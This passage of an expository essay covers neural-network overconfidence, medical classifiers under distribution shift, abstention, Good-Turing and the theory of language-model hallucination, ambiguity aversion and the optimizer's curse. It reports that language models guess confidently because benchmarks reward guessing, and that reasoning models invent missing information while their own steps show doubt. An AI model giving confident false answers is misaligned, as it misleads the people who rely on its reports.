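and unless b is exactly zero, p goes to 0 or 1 as x grows. Suppose the training inputs lie between 0 and 1, and that the score there is 4x − 2. Inside that range the probabilities run from 12% to 88%. At x = 3 the score is 10 and the probability is 99.995%, although the learner has seen nothing beyond x = 1.

The theorem covers ReLU, but many newer networks use smoother functions. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, measured a network that uses one of these, GELU, and found that its output also kept growing in magnitude in both directions. A more important limitation is that real images cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data, since no pixel can be brighter than white. The theorem therefore shows that high confidence is no evidence that an image is near the training data, but it does not show that an X-ray from another hospital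 will produce high confidence.

Under many realistic changes, the opposite happens. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight data sets with shifts such as blur, noise and a change from photographs to drawings. As the images became less familiar, the predictions often moved towards a constant value close to the best forecast possible without seeing the image. For a classifier, that forecast is the frequency of each class in training.

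Their explanation concerns the network's last layer, which computes a score w·h + b from a list of features h. The features respond to patterns that were common in training. When blur or noise destroys those patterns, h often shrinks, which moves the score toward the constant b. This is compatible with the theorem, because multiplying an input by a large number makes h grow instead.

Drifting towards the training frequencies is a safe failure for a data set with ten equally common classes, since the network then gives each class 10%. But medical data sets are seldom balanced. In the first COVID-19 data set, 312 of the 112,528 images were positive, or 0.28%. A network that drifted to these frequencies would give an unrecognisable X-ray a 99.7% probability of being free of COVID-19, which a doctor would read as a confident negative. If the pneumonia network trained on both hospitals drifted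 the same way, it would give a probability of pneumonia of about 10%, ten times the actual rate in Indiana. An image from a new hospital may also contain a familiar side marker, in which case the feature that responds to it does not shrink.

### Detectors for unfamiliar images

If the forecast doesn't show that an image is unfamiliar, a separate detector might. Some detectors flag an image when the network's highest class probability is low, and some when the networks in an ensemble disagree. Others flag an image when the network's internal features for it are far from those for the training images. Researchers usually test a detector by mixing images from the training collection with images from another collection and measuring how well it separates the two collections.

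Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to these methods in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A low class probability means that an image is hard to classify, which can be true of an ordinary image on the border between two classes. An unfamiliar image can also get a high probability. In their example, a network that separates cats from dogs may give an aeroplane a high probability of being one of them if the picture has some feature that distinguishes the two animals. Feature distance can fail too, because training keeps the features that separate the classes and may discard the ones that would show that an aeroplane is neither. They argue that larger models, more data and better estimates of epistemic uncertainty don't solve the problem, because the network never learned to tell where an image came from.

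Even a perfect detector of images from outside the training domain would not tell a doctor whether the diagnosis is wrong. In the pneumonia study, a network could recognise an Indiana X-ray 96% of the time, so a good detector would flag almost all of them. Yet the networks trained at a single hospital did about as well in Indiana as at home, as far as 39 cases can show, so rejecting every flagged image would have thrown away most of whatever use they had there. A detector can also miss errors on familiar images. If a patient at the home hospital has a collapsed lung but no chest tube, a classifier that relies on chest tubes will get the diagnosis wrong, even though the X-ray came from the usual scanner and nothing about it is foreign.

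The detectors are still useful for catching gross errors. If somebody sends a chest classifier a picture of a knee, any diagnosis is worthless, and distance in feature space will probably reveal the mistake.

### Abstention and the hypothesis class

Rocha and colleagues argue that no detector added to a finished network can work in general. Abstaining implies that the data leave the answer open, and whether they do depends on which hypotheses the learner considers. For example, they trained learners on the function sin(x² + y²), using 1,200 points between 1 and 2.2 units from the centre, and tested them on points between 2.2 and 4 units away. One learner, a program that searches through formulas, recovered the function exactly.

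Because a sine wave repeats every 2π, the formula connects many distant points to the training data. At a distance of 3, x² + y² is 9. Subtracting 2π gives about 2.72, which has the same sine and is the value of x² + y² at points 1.65 units from the centre, well inside the training range. The formula and the training data together determine the answers to 56.3% of the distant questions. These questions happened to be farther from the data, on average, than those that remained open (1.16 against 0.82), so a detector based on distance ranked the two groups in the wrong order. Ranking them by the disagreement among six ordinary networks also gave the wrong order.

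The example shows well that distance and ignorance are different, but it is a weaker argument against detectors. The six networks had an average error of 4.43 on the questions that the formula could answer and 4.21 on the others, for a function whose values stay between −1 and 1. Anyone relying on those networks should have abstained on all the distant points, which the distance detector flagged. Rocha and colleagues call this a false abstention on the 56.3%, but by their own principle it is false only for a learner that has the formula.

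A learner also needs a way to notice that its hypothesis class is too small. Rocha and colleagues tested this by removing the sine from the program's available operations. The best remaining formula was wrong, but it still beat its nearest rival by more than twice the margin that they required for a clear winner. Its errors, which were far larger than the noise could explain, revealed the problem. Checking the size of the errors works when the data are almost free of noise. With X-rays, nobody knows whether an AUC of 0.82 means that the hypothesis is wrong or that lungs with and without the disease often look alike. Worse, a classifier that reads side markers would pass the check, since it fits confounded data almost perfectly.

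The set of formulas can also be too large. If it includes a grue-like formula that equals the sine up to the edge of the training data and zero beyond it, the data no longer settle any of the distant questions. So the 56.3% depends on both the data and the set of formulas. Rocha and colleagues seem right that abstention needs such a set, but they go too far in claiming that a learner must commit to one exact hypothesis to know what its data leave open. Young's learner assigned a probability of one half to each value of the hidden bit, which accurately expressed its ignorance.

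An X-ray learner that kept both the lung rule and the marker rule would refer a patient to a radiologist whenever the two disagreed. It would refer no one if it had only the marker rule, and everyone if it allowed every possible rule. Deciding which rules to consider takes medical knowledge, and choosing between them takes labelled images from the new hospital, though it may not take many. If a hospital's images resembled those from Qatar and Bangladesh, testing the Guangzhou classifier on 20 of its own healthy patients would produce about eight false alarms on average, with less than a 1% chance of two or fewer. Missed cases take longer to find, because at Indiana's rate of 1% a hospital has to X-ray about 2,000 people to get 20 with pneumonia.

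## Language models and facts seen only once

A language model can fail even on a familiar kind of question, whereas the X-ray classifiers often failed because the images came from somewhere new. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

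A large language model is a neural network that first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. A learner can infer a lot about the spring at 600 grams from readings at 500 and 700, but it can infer nothing about Kalai's birthday from the many other birthdays in that text. A learner that has never seen an arbitrary fact like this has to look it up, guess, or admit that it doesn't know.

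### The Good-Turing estimate

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out how to estimate the chance of meeting something new while they were breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. Suppose a collector catches ten butterflies in a forest: four of one species, three of another, and one each of three more. The observed frequencies already add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a new species. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is the share of the catch whose species appears exactly once:

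3/10 = 30%

To see why this works, take each butterfly out in turn and check whether the other nine include its species. They do for the seven butterflies of the two common species, but not for the other three. So three of the ten would have been new if the collector had caught them last. In symbols, a species that makes up a share p of the forest's butterflies appears exactly once in a catch of n with probability n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1). The expected share of single catches is therefore the sum, over all species, of

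p × (1 − p)^(n − 1)

This is also the probability that none of the first n − 1 butterflies belongs to the species and the next one does. The estimate is right on average for a catch of n − 1, and with a large catch the difference of one hardly matters. With only ten butterflies, 30% is a rough figure.

Unlike the rule of succession, which needs a list of the possible colours, this method works without a list of species. It also gives a probability for "other", which Draper could not do for the price of oil. But that probability applies only to further independent draws from the same source, so the collector can't use it to predict how many new species will turn up on another island.

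### From single mentions to errors

Kalai and his colleagues apply the estimate to facts. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears there only once, about 20% of new statements from the same source would be about people whose birthday the training text doesn't include. They argue that a pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which didn't include questions or the option of saying "I don't know".

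The newer theorem, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, assumes an idealised world. Every question has one right answer, chosen at random from a list and independently of all the other answers. The training text consists of N questions with responses, and each response is either the right answer or "I don't know". Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

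error rate ≥ s − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- The error rate is the chance that the model gives a wrong answer to a question drawn from the same source as the training text.
- s is the share of the N training examples whose question receives an answer exactly once in the text.
- K is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays it is 364, so 2/K is about 0.5%.
- The term with N allows for chance in the sample.
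- δ measures miscalibration, in a sense explained below.

The proof compares the model's output with its training text. A response is "favoured" if the model gives it a probability above 1/K. Suppose the model treats all dates alike when it has no information.

1. About a share s of new text would answer questions that the training text never answered. The model gives each date 1/365 for those, so the true answers are not favoured.
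2. A calibrated model produces unfavoured responses as often as the text does, which is at least about s of the time.
3. Only two responses to a question are acceptable, the right answer and "I don't know". If they are unfavoured, each has a probability of at most 1/K, so together they account for at most 2/K of the model's output.
4. The remaining unfavoured responses, at least s − 2/K of the output, are errors.

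A model that bets everything on one date for each unknown person does no better, because that date is wrong 364 times in 365.

The bound depends more on sample size than the 20% example suggests. With s at 20% and δ at zero, the chance term is 90% for 10,000 training examples, so the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. The guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. Kalai and his colleagues also prove that some calibrated method has an error rate of at most about s when N is large, so the bound can't be improved much.

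Calibration in this theorem concerns how well the model predicts text, which is different from its meaning in the first section. Here δ is the difference between how often the model's own responses are favoured and how often the text's responses are. Obituary writers know the date of birth and state it, so a model that predicts obituaries well will state dates just as readily, even for people it has never read about. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be a badly calibrated predictor of obituaries.

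Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If the total probability of the favoured responses were too high or too low, multiplying their probabilities by a constant would improve the model's predictions, and pretraining adjusts the model to make improvements of this kind. It is therefore reasonable to assume that a model is calibrated just after pretraining.

### What the bound leaves out

The singleton bound comes from a more general theorem about telling valid statements from invalid ones. Kalai and his colleagues imagine a test set in which half the statements are true and half are random errors, and they use the model as a classifier that accepts any statement to which it gives a high enough probability. The model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier. The classifier rejects true statements of facts the model has never seen. If these make up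 a share s of the true half, they are s/2 of the whole test set, so the model's error rate when generating text is at least about s.

Other causes of misclassification lead to errors in the same way. A trigram model, an older kind that chooses each word from the previous two, cannot use earlier words to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", so it must be wrong half the time if both are equally common. More text would not help, because realizability fails, meaning that no model of this kind can make the distinction. Letter counting also produces errors. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", probably because models receive text in chunks of several letters. A related model gave the correct answer, 1, after spelling out the word.

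The singleton bound also gives no useful information about facts that the text repeats. The names of capital cities appear so often that s is zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Book and article references usually appear many times too, yet models have often invented them, so a low share of single mentions does not guarantee a low error rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest, perhaps rightly, that the network is worse than a database at storing titles.

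In practice, rare facts are also less arbitrary than the theorem assumes. A little-known person's native language may appear only once in the training text, but the person's name and home town make it fairly easy to guess. Birthdays fit the assumption much better. False statements in the training text would probably raise the error rate, so the theorem's bound, which ignores them, is conservative.

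The bound applies to a calibrated model that has only its training text. After pretraining, developers train models further on people's ratings and on tasks with checkable answers, which can make a model decline to answer where pretraining alone would have led it to give a date. A model with access to search can look the birthday up. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, contrary to several writers' claims that hallucinations are inevitable. Kalai and his colleagues prove this with the simple example of a program that uses a database of questions and a calculator to answer what it can and says "I don't know" to everything else.

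*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), by Miranda Muqing Miao and Michael Kearns, is the closest thing to a published objection. Miao and Kearns tried to treat the earlier bound as an equation and measure how much single mentions and miscalibration each contribute. The coefficients varied so much between models and data sets that they kept only the qualitative relationship. They also point out that miscalibration depends on the true distribution of the facts, which researchers often can't observe. Kalai and colleagues cite the study as largely supporting them. Both descriptions seem fair, because the theorem explains why models make errors on rare facts but isn't suited to calculating a particular model's error rate.

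### Tests that reward guessing

Later training could teach models to abstain, but Kalai and his colleagues argue that they still guess because of how they are tested. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A randomly guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point and loses nothing if it is wrong, so a model maximizes its expected score by never abstaining. They surveyed ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but under its instructions such an answer could score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

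Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Right minus wrong | −4.8 | −56.2 |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but was wrong nearly four times as often. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and its accuracy rose slightly above o4-mini's, at 21.8% against 20.2%. It gained 5.8 points by answering about an additional 62% of the questions. Only roughly one in eleven of those extra answers was right, so someone who wanted reliable facts would have been better off without them.

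The argument about incentives is sound, and it also holds for models with search when the search finds nothing. It is less certain that these incentives are the main reason hallucinations persist. That depends on how much developers rely on such scores when choosing training methods, which the survey of tests doesn't measure.

### The confidence threshold

A penalty for wrong answers removes the reward for guessing. Choose a threshold t between 0 and 1, and give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. A model that is right with probability p has an expected score from answering of

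p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than abstaining if this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The term pt cancels from both sides, leaving

p > t

With t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.) If a model's confidence is 80%, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. Guessing a birthday at random has an expected score of almost −3. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9.

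Earlier versions of the American SAT used penalties of this sort. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself and adding it to the tests that developers already care about. A model could then guess only when guessing is harmless. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely name a threshold, so a model that does well on such a test may still misjudge how much harm an error would do in ordinary use. Irreversible errors need more than a slightly larger penalty, because an invented weight limit for a lift could kill people, while an invented meaning for an acronym is only a nuisance.

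### Abstention and reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 data sets with more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, or ask about events after the model's training. Others depend on personal opinion or leave out something essential. For example, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog after a vet prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight. The researchers also removed necessary facts from ordinary mathematics and science questions. A response counted as abstention if it declined to answer, expressed uncertainty, or pointed out the problem.

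Models did very well on one set of questions with no known answer but almost never abstained on a set of medical questions with missing information. Making the model larger had almost no effect in a comparison of Llama versions ranging from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

The most surprising result was that two reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, abstained 24% less on average than the versions without reasoning training. They often made up the missing information, sometimes after their written steps had included doubts. Allowing them more steps improved their accuracy on answerable questions but generally made abstention worse. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found internal signs in reasoning models that a problem was unsolvable, even when the models answered it.

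This fits the argument about incentives. Developers usually train reasoning on problems with definite answers and reward only correct ones, so abstaining gets no reward. Kirichenko and her colleagues also followed one model through its training and found that it abstained less after the stage that rewarded checkable answers. The evidence has limits, though. Another language model judged the responses, and its judgments matched human labels only 88% of the time. The models tested are also old by now. And a dog's missing weight differs from a forgotten birthday, because careful reading is enough to notice the missing weight, while recognizing the forgotten birthday requires a model to assess what it has learned.

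### Newer tests with penalties

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models on SimpleQA, first without mentioning any scoring and then with the scoring stated. They also tried a simple precaution in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The table gives the results without stated scoring. The shares of wrong answers were calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty.

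| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with precaution | Wrong, with precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The precaution greatly reduced errors for most of the models, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the precaution raised every model's score. Without it, the scores at that penalty were 0.46 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.22 for Grok 4, 0.18 for GPT-5 and 0.14 for Claude Opus 4.5.

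Without the precaution, all four models scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only when an answer was more than 75% likely to be right. The models abstained more as this threshold rose, but not enough.

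Later models do better on a different test. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Declan Jackson, William Keating and colleagues at the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

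Fable has the highest accuracy, 68%, and an implied error rate of about 22%. The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not right. Carbon's rate is 11%, which together with its net score implies that about 59% of its responses were right and 4.6% were wrong. With no penalty for wrong answers, Fable scores nine points higher. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2. Their scores are equal at a penalty of roughly half a point, so Carbon is the better choice for anyone who would set a higher penalty.

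The hallucination rate is easy to misread on its own, because a program that never answered would have a rate of zero. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest rate on the current list, at 4%. On an earlier version of the list, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion adjustable numbers. Even so, the lowest rates have fallen a lot since the test began. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) described a rate of 51% as one of the lowest. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but removing them lowered most models' net scores.

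### Stated confidence on rare facts

A model could also answer and say how sure it is. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a graph showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after further training. But choosing among four options is much easier than recalling an obscure date. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert-level questions, Kalai and colleagues report that every model then listed scored below 30% and that most had calibration errors above 70%. A model that claimed to be 90% sure and was right 15% of the time would have a calibration error of 75%. These figures predate the latest models, but they show that a model's stated confidence can be nearly worthless on hard questions.

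Good calibration would not be enough either. A model that gave only wrong answers and assigned each one 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but its answers would be useless to anyone who ignored the confidence scores.

For facts seen only once, the evidence is indirect because the people who write test questions generally can't count how often each answer appears in a model's training text. Results on SimpleQA suggest that a model's confidence is somewhat informative about obscure facts but too high. Comparing two answers seems to work better than trusting one. For GPT-5, this check removed about 37% of all responses, and about four fifths of those were wrong. It would probably also have removed DeepSeek-V3's answers about Kalai's birthday, since that model never gave the same date twice. But 14% of GPT-5's responses were wrong and still passed the check, so a model can repeat its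 mistake, like an ensemble whose members all rely on the same side marker.

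## Choosing between a familiar option and an untried one

A language model that answers whenever its confidence passes a threshold takes account of how probable its answer is, but not of how much evidence lies behind that probability. Daniel Ellsberg, an American economist, thought that many reasonable people care about both. In his best-known example, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody will draw one ball at random, and each of these bets pays $100 if it wins:

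| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people prefer the bet on red to the bet on black, and the bet on black or yellow to the bet on red or yellow. Both times they choose the bet whose chances they know. But no single probability for black fits both choices. Call that probability b, so that yellow has probability 2/3 − b:

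- Someone who prefers red to black must think that 1/3 > b.
- Someone who prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" must think that 2/3 > 1/3 + (2/3 − b), which means that b > 1/3.

A dislike of risk can't explain the pattern. Every bet pays either $100 or nothing, so anyone who wants the $100 should take the bet more likely to pay it.

Ellsberg put such choices to leading economists and statisticians and gave them time to reconsider. Some changed their answers to fit a single probability. Others, including Leonard Savage, kept to the usual choices even after seeing that these violated the axioms Savage had devised. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, called the behaviour "deliberate and orderly". He suggested that people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply.

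The axiom is Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a payment that two options share should not affect the choice between them. If the ball is yellow, the bets on red and on black both pay nothing, while "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" both pay $100. The two choices are otherwise identical, so a person who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow".

The usual choices can also cost money. Suppose a woman holds the bet on black and the bet on red or yellow for the same draw. Exactly one of them must win, so together they pay $100. She gives up a cent to swap black for red, and another cent to swap "red or yellow" for "black or yellow". The new pair also pays exactly $100, so she has lost two cents for nothing. A defender of her preferences can answer that she should judge the two bets as a pair, since the unknown proportion doesn't affect their combined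 payout. That is a fair answer, but it means she can't value a bet without knowing what else she holds.

The preference for known chances may also be weaker than the example suggests. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve looked for the chance of red at which people were indifferent between a bet with known chances and one with unknown chances. A rule that treats the two unknown colours as equally likely predicted people's choices better than the rival rules did, and dislike of unknown chances was only a secondary effect.

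### Expected utility and the weight of evidence

Savage's axioms lead to the rule of maximising expected utility. The utility of an outcome measures how much a person values it, so a second million dollars can add less utility than the first. To evaluate an option, she multiplies the utility u(x) of each possible outcome by its probability p(x) and adds the results:

expected utility = Σ p(x) × u(x)

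If she thinks black and yellow are equally likely, she gives black a probability of 1/3, and the bets on red and black have the same expected utility. The rule then gives her no reason to prefer either bet, although she knows the chance of red exactly and is only guessing the chance of black.

The economist John Maynard Keynes had described the difference between the two cases in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). New evidence can raise or lower the probability of a claim, but it always adds to what Keynes called the weight of the evidence. His example was a pair of urns, one with equal numbers of black and white balls and one with an unknown mixture. The probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2 for both, but the weight is greater for the first. Keynes was unsure how weight should affect a decision.

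In Bayesian terms, weight affects how far the next observation would move the probability. With an even prior over the proportions, one white ball from the unknown urn raises the probability of white from 1/2 to 2/3. If a learner has already seen 50 white balls in 100 draws, another white ball raises it only from 1/2 to about 0.505.

Having little evidence about an option can be a reason to choose it when there will be further choices. Suppose a gambler wins $1 if the ball is white, loses $1 if it is black, and may decline any round. For a single round, both urns are worth nothing on average. Over two rounds, with the ball returned after the first, the known urn is still worth nothing, but the unknown urn is worth about 17 cents. Half the time the first ball is white, and the expected gain on the second bet is then 2/3 − 1/3, or 33 cents. Otherwise she stops. Expected utility accounts for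 this advantage without any extra rule, but the advantage depends on the first loss being small. If a black ball would cost her everything she owned, she would need a safer way to find out what the urn contains.

When an expected utility maximiser makes a single irreversible choice, having little evidence behind a probability makes no difference to the decision. Under Savage's theory it shouldn't, but Ellsberg argued that it reasonably can.

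### The worst expectation over a set of priors

In "Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior" (1989), the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for a more cautious rule. The decision maker keeps a set C of probability distributions instead of one. She calculates an option's expected utility under each of them, takes the lowest, and chooses the option for which that lowest figure is highest:

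value of an option = min over p in C of Σ p(x) × u(x)

If C contains every possible mixture of black and yellow and utility is proportional to money, the bet on red is worth $33.33 and the bet on black is worth nothing, because there might be no black balls. The bet on "red or yellow" is worth $33.33, and the bet on "black or yellow" is worth $66.67. The rule therefore reproduces the usual choices, as it does for any smaller set that includes probabilities for black both above and below 1/3.

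People who use the rule may refuse free information. Suppose a woman has a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads, and she can exchange it for $40. Somebody has also drawn a ball from a second urn, which contains black and yellow balls in an unknown proportion. A friend who has seen both the coin and the ball offers to tell her whether they "match", where heads matches black and tails matches yellow. If the chance of black is b, then

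P(heads | match) = (½ × b) / (½ × b + ½ × (1 − b)) = b

and P(heads | no match) is 1 − b. Before the report the chance of heads is exactly 1/2, so the ticket is worth $50 and she keeps it. After either report, the chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. The ticket's worst expectation is now zero, so she takes the $40. Since she can foresee this, she should be willing to pay up to $10 not to hear the report. (A Bayesian with an even prior on b would still put heads at 1/2 and ignore the report.)

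A similar example shows inconsistency over time. In Ellsberg's urn, someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to bet on black or yellow has a 1/3 chance of winning, whatever the mix of black and yellow balls. Before the toss, she considers this as good as a bet on red. If the toss results in a bet on black, that bet's worst-case expected value is zero, and she would pay up to $33 to swap it for a bet on red. But before the toss, she would have rejected a plan to toss the coin and then pay even $1 to switch.

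One reply is that she should choose a complete plan at the start and stick to it. The plan "keep the ticket whatever my friend reports" is worth $50, so hearing the report does no harm. This works only if she is willing to follow the plan when it later looks bad by her own rule. In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed allowing only sets of priors under which later choices agree with earlier plans. In the coin example, widening her set until it qualifies would let the chance of heads be anything from 0 to 1 even before the report. This would make her choices consistent but discard her knowledge that the coin is fair.

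The rule can also be far too cautious. With the full set of mixtures, it favours $100 on red over a million dollars on black, because black's worst expectation is zero for any prize. Ellsberg's own, milder rule takes a weighted average of the expectation under the person's best estimate and the worst expectation. If the best estimate gets a weight of 3/4, the $100 bet on black is worth $25, which is still less than red, but she would switch to black if its prize rose above about $133. Narrowing the set also helps. If it includes only mixtures with at least 10% black balls, a prize above about $333 is enough. Both repairs seem sensible, but somebody has to choose the weight or the limits of the set, and the evidence doesn't determine these choices, just as it doesn't determine a Bayesian's prior.

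### A sure gain of 1 and a possible loss of a billion

An example from discussions of AI safety has much larger stakes. Option A is familiar and gives a utility of +1 for certain. Nobody has tried option B. On one hypothesis, with a probability of about 1%, it is lethal and gives −1,000,000,000. On the other, with about 99%, it gives +10,000,002. If the odds on the lethal hypothesis are exactly 1 to 100, its probability is 1/101 and B's expected utility is

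(−1,000,000,000 + 100 × 10,000,002)/101 = 200/101 = 1.98

This is almost twice the value of A. If the probability is exactly 1%, however, the expected utility is

0.01 × (−1,000,000,000) + 0.99 × 10,000,002 = −99,998

The two probabilities differ by less than one part in 10,000. A is the better choice even if the lethal hypothesis is only a billionth more probable than 1/101.

The figure of 1.98 is useless as an estimate of B's value, because no one knows the probability of an untested hypothesis to nine decimal places. If the probability were 0.5%, B's mean would be about +5 million, and at 1.5% it would be about −5 million. The example doesn't show that maximising the mean is a bad rule, or that every sensible agent would take A.

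But errors in the probability can go in either direction. At 0.98%, B's mean is about +102,000, so an agent who rejects B because the true figure might be 1% has to explain why it couldn't equally be 0.98%. Uncertainty about the probability doesn't by itself count against B either, because the mean changes linearly with the probability. An agent who thinks 0.5% and 1.5% equally likely should value B exactly as if the probability were 1%. The sensitivity of the mean is therefore not a reason to choose A, provided that the agent faces the choice only once, its estimates are unbiased, and its utilities already include everything lost by dying.

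A worst-case rule chooses A if its set of probabilities runs from 0.5% to 1.5%. If the set runs only from 0.5% to 0.9%, it chooses B, whose worst mean is then about 910,000. A stricter rule, which judged each option by its worst outcome with a probability of 1% or more, would treat B as certainly lethal and reject it even if the good outcome were worth a trillion. NASA's choice to launch Challenger was not this close, since waiting was better under almost every estimate of the risk.

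There are two better reasons for caution about B. First, agents usually pick an untried option because it looked better than many others, so they are more likely to have overestimated it than underestimated it. Second, the 1% is mostly epistemic uncertainty, so an agent may be able to reduce it before choosing.

### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler named the first problem the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate is unbiased, with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. Someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average. The average overestimate rises from 0.56 with two options to 1.54 with ten (Smith and Winkler's figures, reproduced in Ben-Haim's 2019 *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*), and it is about 2 with 30.

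Ben-Haim gives a short proof that choosing the option with the highest estimate never leads to underestimating its value on average, whatever the true values are. Let V\* and μ\* be the estimate and true value of the chosen option, and let V′ and μ′ be those of the option with the highest true value.

1. Since μ′ is at least as large as μ\*, V\* − μ\* is at least V\* − μ′.
2. Since V\* is the highest estimate, V\* − μ′ is at least V′ − μ′.
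3. The estimates are unbiased, so V′ − μ′ is zero on average. The average of V\* − μ\* is therefore zero or more.

The curse weakens when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. With three true values of −1, 0 and 1, their original paper gave an average overestimate of 0.22. Their *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) traces this figure to a simulation error and raises it to 0.54. The decision maker still picks the best of the three options 73% of the time. Errors that all the estimates share also weaken the curse. If an oil company overestimates the oil in a field, every plan for developing the field looks too good, and no plan gains an advantage from the mistake.

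Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, places the fault in the forecast of how well decisions will turn out, and stresses that the curse does not mean the decisions are bad. This is right when the estimates are equally reliable, because the highest one is still the best bet, but when their reliability differs, the ranking can be wrong too. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The first is accurately labelled 50. The other nine each hold 45, but their labels contain random errors, each the difference between the rolls of two 20-sided dice, and range from 36 to 60. Someone who chose the box marked 60 would get five fewer coins than the first box holds.

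The Bayesian remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior. If the true values have a normal prior with mean m and variance τ², and the error has variance σ², the posterior mean is

m + (V − m) × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls every estimate towards the prior mean, and noisy estimates most of all. In hierarchical Bayes, which Gelman also recommends, the learner estimates m and τ from the options themselves. The nine noisy labels have a mean of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5. The dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5, which leaves about 5 for real differences between the boxes. A learner should therefore keep about 7% of each label's distance from the mean. The estimate for the box marked 60 shrinks to 49.4 coins, so the first box, with 50, is now the best choice.

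With the right prior, shrinkage removes the bias completely. Suppose ten options have true values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors have the same distribution. The highest estimate is 2.18 on average, but the true value of that option is only 1.09 on average. Shrinkage halves every estimate, which corrects the 2.18 to 1.09. This works because a posterior mean is already the average true value given all the estimates. The learner chooses using those same estimates, so the choice adds no information that is not already in the posterior.

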